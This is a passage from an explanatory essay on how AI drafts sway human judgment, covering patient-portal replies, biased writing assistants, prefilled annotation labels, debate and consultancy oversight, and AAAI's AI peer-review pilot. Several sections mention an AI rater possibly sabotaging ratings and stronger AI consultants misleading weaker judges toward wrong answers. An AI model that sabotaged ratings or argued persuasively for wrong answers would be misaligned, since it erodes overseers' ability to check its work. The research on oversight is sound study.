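4. The clinician edits the draft, or ignores it and starts with a blank page.
5. The clinician sends the reply under their own name.

More than 100 health systems already use such tools, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

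Suppose a patient writes that his calf has been sore since a long flight. The AI-drafted reply explains that soreness after sitting still is common, recommends stretching, and suggests an appointment if the pain lasts more than a week. Every sentence may be true, but a sore calf after a flight can also be a sign of a blood clot, so someone has to decide whether he should be seen today. The draft assumes he can wait and doesn't point out that this is a decision. A clinician starting with a blank page might have asked whether the leg was swollen.

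Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, worked with 13 doctors and nurses to identify eight kinds of content in clinicians' replies. They compared how often each kind appeared in clinicians' replies and in drafts by three small language models that a hospital could run on its own computers.

| Content of the reply | Clinicians | Models without special instructions |
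|---|---|---|
| A question about symptoms | 36% | 2% |
| A question about medication | 30% | 5% |
| A medical assessment | 34% | 89% |
| A treatment plan | 19% | 82% |

The clinicians often asked for more information, while the models usually went straight to an assessment and a plan. Describing the eight kinds of content to the models raised the share of drafts with a symptom question to 26%, but barely changed how often they went straight to an assessment and a plan. Some of the clinicians were paid to write ideal replies using the same list as a guide, so busy clinicians may ask fewer questions than the table suggests.

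Seegmiller and colleagues also estimated how much work a clinician would save by editing a draft into the reply they would have written alone. Drafts from the best models would save about 25%, and a reply by another clinician would save 24%. Much of a reply therefore seems to be a judgment call. For example, some clinicians leave out advice on what to do if things get worse, because they think it burdens patients more than it helps them.

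### Whose assessment reaches the patient

An early experiment suggests that clinicians keep much of an AI draft rather than turning it back into the reply they would have written. In 2023, six cancer doctors answered invented patient messages, first by themselves and then by editing GPT-4's drafts (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024, *The effect of using a large language model*). The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited replies 160.

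The edited replies also resembled the drafts in content and differed clearly from the replies doctors wrote alone. Doctors writing alone more often told the patient to come in or said what they would do next. The drafts contained more education and self-care advice.

Agreement between doctors also rose, from 0.10 to 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of that rise may be harmless, because the doctors could all leave in the same educational paragraph. But doctors who wanted help only with wording would have kept disagreeing about what the patient should do. Chen and colleagues suspect that the doctors sometimes adopted the model's assessment instead of using the model to express their own.

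In 11 of 156 ratings, the doctors judged that a draft could cause severe harm if left unedited, and in one rating they judged that it could cause death. Most of the harmful drafts contained errors in assessing or communicating how urgent the case was.

Biro and colleagues (2025) ran a simulation, published in *npj Digital Medicine*, to test whether doctors catch such errors. Twenty primary care doctors from the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four drafts contained serious errors: a misspelt drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, missed signs of a possible blood clot, and a child's diabetic emergency mistaken for a stomach bug.

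PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* reports that at least 13 of 20 doctors missed each of four errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. On average, a doctor missed two thirds of the errors, and only one doctor corrected all four. According to Medical Economics, 35% to 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unchanged. So for each faulty draft, at least a fifth of the doctors edited it but left the error in. A hospital that counts edits as evidence of careful review would have counted those replies as checked.

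Ninety percent of the doctors said they trusted the drafts, and 75% considered them safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 sound drafts may have made the doctors less vigilant.

The simulation had no group that answered without drafts, so it can't show how many doctors would have missed the clot or the diabetic emergency without one. It does show that a doctor's review is a weak safeguard against a bad draft. But twenty doctors answering invented messages can't provide a reliable error rate for ordinary practice, where clinicians may know the patient.

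### What happens in working hospitals

Hospital clinicians often don't use AI-drafted replies to patients. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 staff at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024. They used 19.4% of the drafts. Replies went out 6.76% sooner, although staff needed slightly more steps to send them. The software also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that never received a reply, which gave staff more text to read for no benefit.

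*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) found higher use in a Dutch hospital, where clinicians started from the draft for 58% of messages. When they kept more than a tenth of a draft, they kept about 86% of it on average. They wrote those replies faster but spent longer reading before they acted, so they saved no time overall.

The drafts may still make the work feel easier. *A Review on Artificial Intelligence as a Solution to Burnout* describes a pilot in which clinicians' average task load score fell from 61 to 47, while reply times did not change. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* finds the same pattern more widely. In live pilots, clinicians seldom used the drafts and did not consistently save time, but they felt less burdened. They edited nearly every draft they used, so they may be more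 careful with real patients than the doctors in the simulation were.

Clinicians also seem to avoid many of the worst drafts. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) ran an automated checker on 1,570 drafts, 132 of which clinicians had used. The checker found an average of 0.27 errors per used draft and 0.69 per discarded one. Used drafts were less likely to leave part of the patient's question unanswered, include another patient's data or greet the patient by the wrong name.

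Clinicians may use few AI drafts partly because the drafts are poor. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 messages without knowing which system had written them. Drafts from Epic, a medical records software company, averaged 2.95 out of 5 for quality. Drafts from two systems run by the clinicians' own institution, built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 4.27 and 4.39, and the clinicians expected to edit them less. Newer models have since surpassed GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If clinicians come to use most drafts, the judgment reserved for them will depend much more on how well they review the drafts.

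### Writing assistants that favour one opinion

A clinician who reads a draft and then writes a new reply has still seen the model's answer, even though usage figures count the ignored draft as having no effect. Experiments with writing assistants suggest that merely seeing suggestions can change what people think.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused, and the researchers had secretly instructed it to argue for one side.

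People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Writers' own views also shifted, but less. In a survey afterwards, 45% of people with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone.

Haste explains only part of the assistant's influence. It was strongest on people who finished in under 160 seconds, but it also affected those who took four to six minutes. Most people didn't notice that the assistant was one-sided. Only 10% of those who already agreed with it found its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed.

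*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two later experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. On a five-point scale, those whose assistant favoured the tests ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people who wrote alone. Reading a list of the assistant's arguments before writing had a weaker effect, so new information doesn't fully explain the change. About 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its words, but their views also shifted.

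In the second experiment, 1,097 people stated their views weeks before writing about a topic such as the death penalty or fracking. They still moved towards the assistant's side. This gives some reason to doubt that answering first protects people from the assistant's influence, although a survey from weeks ago is easier to forget than an answer still on the screen. The researchers warned some participants beforehand that the assistant was biased and told others afterwards, but neither message reduced the shift. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning has to appear beside the suggestions to work.

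The experiments measured only short-term changes in people's views and can't show why those views changed. People may have adjusted their views to fit what they had written, or inferred their views from it. If so, a clinician who keeps signing replies that recommend waiting a week might come to see a week as the normal wait. That is speculative, since clinicians have training and see how patients fare. But "It changes our mindset" was how a doctor who had tried editing drafts in another experiment described the same worry.

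### Checking a text and composing one

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, showed 19 people replays of their writing sessions with an opinionated AI assistant and asked what they had been thinking at each point. Most had begun with their own ideas, such as a memory or something they had read. When they paused, a suggestion appeared within a second or two, and they began to consider whether they agreed with it. One participant said, "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading."

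Writers could easily agree with suggestions that differed from what they had planned to write. One had planned to concentrate on the benefits of social media but accepted several critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Others rejected a suggestion and then argued against it, so the assistant's suggestion still determined their topic. They felt in control anyway because they could delete anything they disliked, although they couldn't choose which ideas the assistant offered.

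Bhat and colleagues also reanalysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. People took about 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5% sooner, partly because they spent time evaluating its suggestions.

Doctors can let an AI draft stand even when they would have given different advice. In Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), *Editing with AI*, nine eye surgeons in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. Each question got one answer written from scratch, one made by editing a GPT-4o draft directly, and one made by telling the model how to revise a draft. When editing directly, the doctors changed only 34 of the 144 drafts (23.6%). One kept advice that a patient wait a week before washing their hair, although he would have said two weeks, because it was "not completely wrong".

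If one week is also safe, that surgeon deferred to the draft without missing an error. Checking only for errors is also a poor way to find omissions. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, points out that readers have to recognise what is absent to find an omission. The reply about the sore calf doesn't mention blood clots, so checking its sentences for errors won't reveal that omission. The eye surgeons made 14 additions to the drafts they edited directly, compared with 39 deletions and 27 substitutions. The small number of additions doesn't prove they missed anything, since the drafts were already about four times as long as the doctors' own answers. Omissions are easier to find when the reader has something to compare the text with. Comparing a draft with the patient's message can reveal an unanswered question, which may be why clinicians used fewer of the drafts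 with that fault, but it can't reveal a question the patient didn't know to ask.

People who write from scratch also forget things. One surgeon, writing a list of dos and don'ts from memory, kept wondering what she had left out. Other doctors, who didn't know how each answer was produced, rated the answers based on drafts as more accurate, more complete and less likely to cause harm. They rated 14 of the answers written from scratch as harmful, compared with 7 of the directly edited drafts and 5 of those revised by instruction. Patients didn't rate the answers, and the surgeons thought many drafts were too long for patients. Still, a tired doctor's one-line reply doesn't clearly express medical judgment better than a good draft the doctor has read properly.

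Drafts also saved time, mainly when doctors did not change them. Doctors took 52 seconds on average to write an answer themselves and 28 seconds to handle a draft they could edit directly. But the drafts they changed took 50 seconds, which implies about 21 seconds for the others. The doctors may have mostly edited drafts that answered harder questions. Even so, an organisation that plans on the full saving is relying on its staff to approve most drafts unchanged.

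### Deciding first and drafting afterwards

In a different design, the person makes the decisions first and the AI then helps with the wording. The clinician opens the message about the sore calf with no draft on the screen and types, "See today. Ask if swollen or red. No stretching." The model then turns this into a courteous reply. The manager of the furniture shop could enter £20 and an offer to mend the sofa leg, and the agent would write the letter.

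The short note also makes the finished text easier to check. If the clinician wrote "see today" and the reply doesn't mention today, the omission is visible. A note can't help with something the clinician forgot, but a blank field for how soon the patient should be seen could remind the clinician to decide without recommending an answer. Seegmiller and colleagues suggest a similar approach, where the software names a kind of content for the clinician to consider instead of writing it.

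The model could still add decisions of its own. To turn a ten-word note into a 160-word reply, it has to supply reasons and perhaps extra advice, and the farm analysts showed how readily people adopt an agent's reasons as their own. The software could limit this by highlighting every sentence that goes beyond the note.

The eye surgeons' experiment tested something close to this design. In one method of revising drafts, the doctors said what they wanted changed and the model rewrote the text. They found this the least demanding method, and one said it made additions easier because the model fitted them in. But the model carried out instructions incorrectly in five cases, for example by deleting the wrong sentence, and answers that needed revision took 85 seconds on average. The experiment shows that a model can usually carry out a doctor's decisions. It doesn't show whether doctors decide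 differently when they haven't seen a draft, because these doctors read a complete one before giving any instructions.

Software that writes up a consultation often comes closer to letting the doctor decide first, because the doctor may have examined the patient and explained the plan before the model drafts the note. *Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden* pooled 17 studies that included time spent reviewing and editing, and found that AI tools significantly reduced documentation time. The one study of patient messages found no significant change. The results varied widely, and their pattern could mean that some disappointing studies went unpublished. Notes are also longer than messages, so the difference may have nothing to do with who decides first.

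For messages, deciding first would probably take longer than editing a draft. The surgeons' own answers averaged only about 90 characters, so the 52 seconds they needed is a rough guide to how long it takes to decide and type a note. That is 24 seconds more than handling a finished draft, or 20 minutes a day for a clinician with fifty messages, not counting time spent checking the model's text. A clinic could save some of this time by keeping ready-made drafts for routine matters such as opening hours, and asking for the clinician's decision first when a message mentions a symptom.

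## Human labels for training and testing AI

AI developers also reserve judgments for people. A *label* is an answer that someone attaches to an example so that a model can be trained or tested on it. It may record a fact, such as whether a sentence is true, or a judgment, such as whether a comment is abusive or which of two replies is better.

Language models learn from such judgments through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of replies, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which reply they will prefer. Developers then train the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. When they test the trained model, they often treat people's labels as the correct answers. The labels are useful in both training and testing because they come from outside the model.

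AI systems now do some of this rating. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) give three reasons for keeping people involved even if AI raters become better on average. People may still do better on some kinds of case, an AI rater might one day sabotage the ratings, and people are by definition more accurate about what people want. The last reason holds only if the preferences people record are their own.

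Labelling by hand is slow, so many projects have a model fill in the labels first and ask human annotators to correct them. This is pre-drafting, and it can make the model look better than it is.

### How prefilled labels raise a model's score

Suppose annotators sort 100 comments into "abusive" and "acceptable", and a model does the same. Working unaided, the annotators agree with the model on 70. The company then shows them the model's label first, and they accept it on half of the 30 comments where they would have disagreed. Measured agreement rises to 85, although the model hasn't changed. If $a$ is the unaided agreement and $s$ is the share of would-be disagreements in which annotators accept the model's label,

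$$\text{measured agreement} = a + s(1-a)$$

The formula assumes that nobody changes an answer just to contradict the model.

The new labels also distort comparisons with other models. Suppose another model matches the unaided annotators on 80 comments, including 10 of the 15 whose labels changed. Because there are only two possible labels, it loses a point on each of those 10 and gains one on each of the other 5. Its score falls to 75, so it looks worse than the first model even though it matched the unaided annotators more often.

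Annotators who see a model's suggestions will also agree more with each other, which projects often take as a sign of quality. Suppose half of all comments are abusive and three annotators each label 80% of each kind correctly. If they work independently and all choose "abusive", the odds that they are right are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1. If all three accept the suggestion of an equally accurate model, the odds are only 4 to 1. *JABER* (2026), which proposes a method for checking labels from people and models, warns that conventional checks can count agreement caused by a shared bias as strong evidence.

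### Checking emissions figures

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) studied prefilled labels on a task with right answers. The researchers recruited 2,784 US residents through a crowdworking site. Each person looked at ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a claim such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", which the person had to mark as correct or incorrect. The researchers wrote these claims themselves so they could control the errors.

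They randomly varied three features of the task:

- Half of the annotators had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one. The others only had to reject it.
- The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong.
- Half of the annotators could earn £0.75 on top of their £1.95 pay by finishing among the most accurate tenth.

The researchers scored everyone on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure. Annotators who had to type corrections rejected fewer of both the wrong and the correct figures, and were slightly more accurate overall (68% against 66%). The difference in accuracy disappeared once the researchers adjusted for annotators' characteristics and the time they took.

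The extra typing therefore made people more likely to accept the AI's answer but did not make them less accurate overall. This is still a problem if a wrong figure in the data does more harm than a needless correction. The researchers suggest having one group judge the figures and another correct them, so that disagreeing takes no more effort than agreeing.

Neither the bonus nor the early errors had a clear effect. People who had just seen three wrong figures in a row were no better at catching later ones. They may have judged each table on its own, as the researchers suggest, or they may not have noticed the early errors.

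Beck and colleagues call annotators' attitudes to AI the strongest predictor of performance. About 1,230 of the annotators had answered a survey on AI and automation a week earlier. Those with a favourable view accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate, while sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. The researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain the difference. Still, AI researchers probably like AI more than most people do, so they may miss more errors when they check their own systems' labels.

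Annotators caught 82% of the figures with misspelt digits, but only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. Review seems to work much better for mistakes that are visible on the page. Every group in the experiment saw prefilled labels, so the experiment can compare ways of presenting them but can't show how much harm they did. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), a review of labelling in education research, cites evidence that prefilled labels can make people less accurate when the model is wrong.

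### Labels that have no right answer

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) did include an unaided group, on a task that depends on interpretation. In the preregistered experiment, 410 annotators read extracts from community conversations, mainly in New York, about how people had coped with COVID-19 and decided whether to get vaccinated. For the New York extracts, they chose from 20 themes, such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labelled each of 200 extracts, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some annotators saw themes suggested by GPT-4, shown as a plain list, a list attributed to AI, or options already highlighted on the form.

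Annotators took longer with the suggestions, spending 66 to 79 seconds on an extract instead of 54, though part of the increase came from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Those who had suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the community better, but they failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the others.

GPT-4's suggestions greatly changed which labels annotators chose. The majority of annotators chose 40% of GPT-4's themes without seeing the suggestions, and between 81% and 87% when they saw them, depending on how the form presented them. All five annotators chose 8% of GPT-4's themes when they worked unaided and 38% when the form had already highlighted them.

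These changes raised GPT-4's F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses labels or adds extra ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. The score of Llama, a model from Meta, similarly rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

The suggestions could also have changed what a health department learned from the conversations. Unaided annotators found 4 extracts in which people based their vaccination decision on data, making this the rarest personal motive. Annotators who saw GPT-4's list found 19, which tied this motive for second most common.

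Perhaps the unaided labels were worse, because people considering 20 themes will overlook some. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which had people and models label what short texts reveal about their writers, found several such oversights. For example, annotators missed that someone who writes "This doesn't look vegetarian!" in Italian may well be a vegetarian, and the model caught it. Some of GPT-4's higher score may therefore reflect better labels, in which case 0.47 was too low. The scores alone aren't enough to distinguish better labels from deference.

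Taking the suggestions from a different model would solve only part of the problem. GPT-4's themes matched Llama's with a score of 0.62, higher than either model's score against people's themes. Annotators who followed Llama's suggestions would probably have raised GPT-4's score too.

In *The Explanation Makes Sense*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) asked 124 people to classify three short news extracts each as left, centre or right before seeing a GPT-4 model's label. After seeing the label with either a one-sentence or a three-point explanation, they classified the extract again. Agreement with the model rose from 63.4% to 68.3% with the short explanation and from 59.1% to 75.3% with the long one. By the formula above, the net reduction was about 13% of the initial disagreements in the first group and 40% in the second.

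Political slant is open to interpretation, but this model labeled it poorly. Its label matched the usual rating of the publisher about half the time, whereas two trained researchers matched that rating on 90% and 82% of the same articles. Participants became more confident whether or not the model's label matched the publisher's rating. Nobody reread the extracts without the AI's label, so rereading alone may explain some of the changes.

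### Preferences that people barely hold

People who compare two AI replies often have no settled view of which is better. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two replies and explain why. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the rejected reply as the chosen one. Participants objected in only 9% of the 200 cases. One praised the swapped reply as "specific and accurate", although it called Lucifer a planet. Some people may have noticed the swap and said nothing, since 40% showed some awareness of it.

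This experiment doesn't measure deference, because nobody in it saw a recommendation. But people who will defend a reply they rejected a minute earlier would presumably also accept many plausible prefilled preferences. As with the farm analysts, their written reasons are weak evidence that the choice was their own.

Ordinary quality checks may not reveal the problem. Wu trained reward models on preference labels after reversing some of them. Reversing 10% at random lowered the models' accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing the closest 30% of comparisons did far more damage than reversing the clearest 30%. Close comparisons are probably also where a suggestion would influence people most.

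Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers should check whether an answer expresses a preference at all before combining it with others. In their study, removing annotators who answered inconsistently changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Labels can therefore be unreliable even without AI suggestions, and hiding the suggestions won't help when annotators have no opinion to report.

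### Help for raters who can't judge the work alone

An independent label is also of little use if the task is too hard for the rater. As models take on work that few people can check, raters will more often need help, which may come from another model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans, warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer might always defer to it. If they did, their labels would add little information beyond the model's answer.

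Jain and colleagues compared ways of helping human raters with a difficult but checkable task, deciding whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model, were factually accurate. They also built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of human raters.

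However, on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest (62% or less), the human majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using people's verdicts on those sentences and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then gave separate groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's output. The table shows how each kind of help changed accuracy on the 280 sentences, compared with no help.

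| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict only | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | Better | Worse |
| Two opposing cases, each with a verdict | No clear change | No clear change |

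Search results with quoted evidence were the only kind of help that significantly improved accuracy overall. Raters given this help didn't see the AI's verdict. When that verdict was right, they were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. When it was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% for raters without help. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the verdict was right, but they did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong.

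With help from the quoted evidence, raters reached a combined accuracy of 91.3%. This probably overstates the benefit of the evidence, because many of them had practised in earlier rounds. In a later round, experienced raters reached a combined 90.3% without help, and the evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing them the full output, with a verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than unaided raters. The right kind of help therefore depends on the rater's experience, and a company that tests its interface only on beginners could choose one that makes raters less accurate once they gain experience.

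Raters who see only the evidence draw their own conclusions, but the AI selects that evidence, so it isn't neutral. The software guaranteed that each quotation appeared on its source page, but a genuine quotation can still mislead if the AI leaves out the next paragraph.

### Consultancy and debate

Researchers have studied one-sided help using an arrangement called *consultancy*. One expert, a person or a model, argues for an assigned answer, which is right half the time. A judge who knows less asks the expert questions and then decides. The agent in the farm trial also argued for a randomly assigned option, but in consultancy one of the answers is wrong. In *debate*, two experts argue for opposite answers, in the hope that each will expose what the other leaves out.

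In an early test, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges answered questions about stories that only the experts could read. With human experts, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled them 40% of the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of these mistakes to the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence.

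When AI models were the experts, judges were right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% after a consultancy, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The models of 2023 were bad at arguing for wrong answers, which partly protected the judges. Later models argue better, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which judges agreed more often with stronger AI consultants and so became less accurate.

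*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested human judges on claims about COVID-19. Among judges who accepted the scientific consensus, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after a debate between AI models, but fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after a consultancy, in which they heard from a single persuasive adviser. These judges had already given an initial answer, so answering first did not protect them from the adviser, and hearing the opposing case apparently helped more.

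In ordinary use, a model usually argues for the answer it selects as correct. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) studied that situation, with weaker models as judges. The judges followed the stronger model's choice less often when an opponent argued against it than when the stronger model argued alone (consultancy). This made them harder to mislead when the choice was wrong, but slightly less accurate when it was right.

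Newer results suggest that people and models respond differently to debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded what judges believed beforehand to separate the effect of the debate from prior knowledge. Human judges improved from 41.3% to 57.6%. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. Replacing human judges with AI would therefore be risky even where debate helps people.

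Debate did not help the fact-checkers in the experiment by Jain and colleagues. Unlike the judges who couldn't read the stories, they could search the web themselves, so an opponent had less to reveal. They also had to read far more text than the other groups, and the AI had not been trained to argue both sides. Debate may help most when judges can't access the evidence themselves. It is also not a permanent solution for overseeing models that become more capable than their judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study of oversight in four games, including debate, which found that success rates fell in all four as the model being overseen became stronger.

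### Independent labels, or informed and cheap ones

Prefilled labels can save a lot of work. In *X-World 1.6* (2026), five annotators needed two days to mark faults in 150 AI-generated videos from scratch, and one day to correct a model's labels. Users of *AIANO* (2026), a tool for finding and annotating documents, finished 40% faster, found more of the relevant documents and made fewer false selections. AIANO also has better search, which may account for much of the gain. The theme-labelling experiment found no saving, perhaps because choosing a theme takes only a click or two, much less effort than marking a fault in a video.

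The purpose of the labels should determine how much independence to give up for speed. Labels that test a model need to be independent of it, since every suggestion that annotators accept counts in its favour. For training on matters of fact, an accurate label is useful even if a model supplied most of it. When developers want to know what people prefer, the added speed isn't worth it if the labels mainly record what the model prefers.

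A project can get some of both with a *blind subset*, a random sample that people label without seeing any suggestions. Annotators correct prefilled labels for everything else. The project reports agreement on the blind subset as the model's score, and the gap between that and agreement on the prefilled items estimates how much the suggestions raised agreement. If agreement is 85% on the prefilled items and 70% on 100 blind ones, the estimated increase is 15 points. The 70% has a margin of error of about 9 points, which a subset of 400 would halve.

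*Modernizing Ground Truth* describes a test of whether a model can replace a human annotator. The test needs at least three people and 50 to 100 examples, which most projects can afford, but a sample that small can't detect slight inflation. It would also be sensible to exclude anyone who spent the previous week correcting the same model's labels, because they may have begun to label the way it does.

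In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three people rated AI-assisted work without knowing which model had helped or what score an AI judge had given. The AI judge's average was 0.33 points higher than theirs for work done with GPT models and 0.16 points higher for work done with Claude models. The blind ratings revealed this difference, which the raters might have copied if they had seen the judge's scores. But the raters agreed only modestly with one another, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.39, so blind labels of this kind are a rough standard for any model.

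Other projects use the model's answer only after people have given theirs. In *DyMT-ESB* (2026), annotators first worked on their own to label conversations for social bias. If an AI judge disagreed, they then saw its label and reasons and decided whether the label was acceptable. They accepted many of these labels, but the researchers did not count the acceptances as agreement. Counting them would have repeated the step from 70 to 85 in the example above.

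In *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026), a person and a model label each item separately, and a second person settles disagreements without knowing which label came from the model. This method misses mistakes that the first person and the model both make. In *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), reviewers see two conflicting AI outputs instead of one suggestion to accept or reject. The conflict gives them a reason to look at the source, but the method can't help when the models give the same wrong answer.

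When several labels are defensible, forcing annotators to agree can remove information that developers need. If three people consider a joke offensive and two don't, a project can keep all five answers rather than record only "offensive". The method in *JABER* also allows a label to stay unresolved, which leaves room for the "I don't know" that AI advice suppressed in the film experiments.

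## Peer review with AI comments but no AI scores

Peer reviewers assess research papers roughly as annotators assess comments. They write down a paper's strengths and weaknesses, give it a score and usually recommend accepting or rejecting it. At large computer science conferences, which publish full papers, senior committee members then read the reviews and recommend a decision.

Some questions in peer review have right answers, such as whether a proof holds. Whether a correct result is important enough to publish is closer to a judgment call. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2014 experiment at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in which two independent committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers. Organisers who want an AI's help can therefore try to have a model look for problems and let people decide how much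 those problems matter.

### Why AAAI added an AI review

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) tried using AI comments without AI scores at its 2026 conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 30,000 initial submissions, up from about 15,000 the year before. AAAI needed over 28,000 committee members, nearly three times as many as in 2025. Growth like this gives reviewers more papers and less time, and forces organisers to recruit less experienced people. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) adds that early-career researchers do much of the work, nearly always unpaid.

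AAAI (2025) promised when it announced the pilot that the AI would not replace any reviewer, score any paper or make any automatic decision. AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) describes the AI review as factual and says that people make the subjective judgments.

The system was built on OpenAI's GPT-5 and could run code and search the web. It examined each paper's story, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance in turn, then drafted a review, criticised the draft and rewrote it. Each review had a synopsis, a summary and lists of strengths and weaknesses. The system took less than a day to review all 22,977 papers that reached full review, at a cost of under a dollar each.

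### Who saw the AI review, and when

In Phase 1, each paper received two human reviews and the AI review. Senior committee members then recommended which papers should continue, and area chairs made their own recommendations. Papers that reached Phase 2 received more human reviews, and their authors could reply to all the reviews, including the AI's. AAAI's instructions to reviewers specified who could see the AI review at each point.

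| Who | When they saw the AI review | What they still had to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Senior members and area chairs | As soon as the system produced it | Whether the paper reached Phase 2, and later whether to recommend acceptance |
| Reviewers of a paper that failed Phase 1 | When AAAI announced the rejection | Nothing |
| Reviewers of a paper in Phase 2 | When authors could reply, after the reviews were in | Whether to revise their review and score |

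Reviewers therefore wrote their own reviews before seeing the AI's, but senior members and area chairs, whose recommendations got many papers rejected, could read the AI's list of weaknesses before any human review arrived. If the two human reviewers disagreed, the AI review could also break the tie, even without a score.

At the end of Phase 2, the senior members and area chairs received a second AI document, which summarized where the reviews, including the AI review, agreed and differed. A criticism the AI raised in August could therefore reappear in October as a point of agreement or dispute.

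### What the AAAI evaluation measured

Biswas and colleagues collected 5,834 survey responses from authors and committee members, who rated individual reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews scored better than human ones on six of nine criteria, including identifying technical errors (by 0.67 points) and raising points the respondent hadn't considered (by 0.61). They scored worse for overemphasising minor issues (by 0.38), making technical errors of their own (by 0.22) and giving wrong or unhelpful suggestions (by 0.11). 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. The survey was voluntary, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented.

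The researchers also planted 783 errors in copies of published papers. The system found 64% of them, compared with 43% for the same kind of model given a single prompt. It caught 76% of the errors in correctness but only 45% of those about a paper's significance. Survey respondents' most common written complaint was also that the AI judged novelty and importance poorly. This supports AAAI's decision to leave the verdict to people, at least with a model from 2025.

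Only 13.8% of committee members said that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6% said it had not. This is weak evidence against anchoring, because about 91% of the committee's responses about AI reviews came from ordinary reviewers, who had written their own reviews before they saw the AI's. Some of them answered after AAAI had rejected the paper. Only 129 responses came from the senior members and area chairs, whom the AI review could have influenced from the start. People are also poor judges of what has influenced them, as the farm analysts showed. Finally, every paper in full review received an AI review, so the pilot had no comparison group to show whether the AI reviews changed any decisions.

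### Comments on reviews that people had already written

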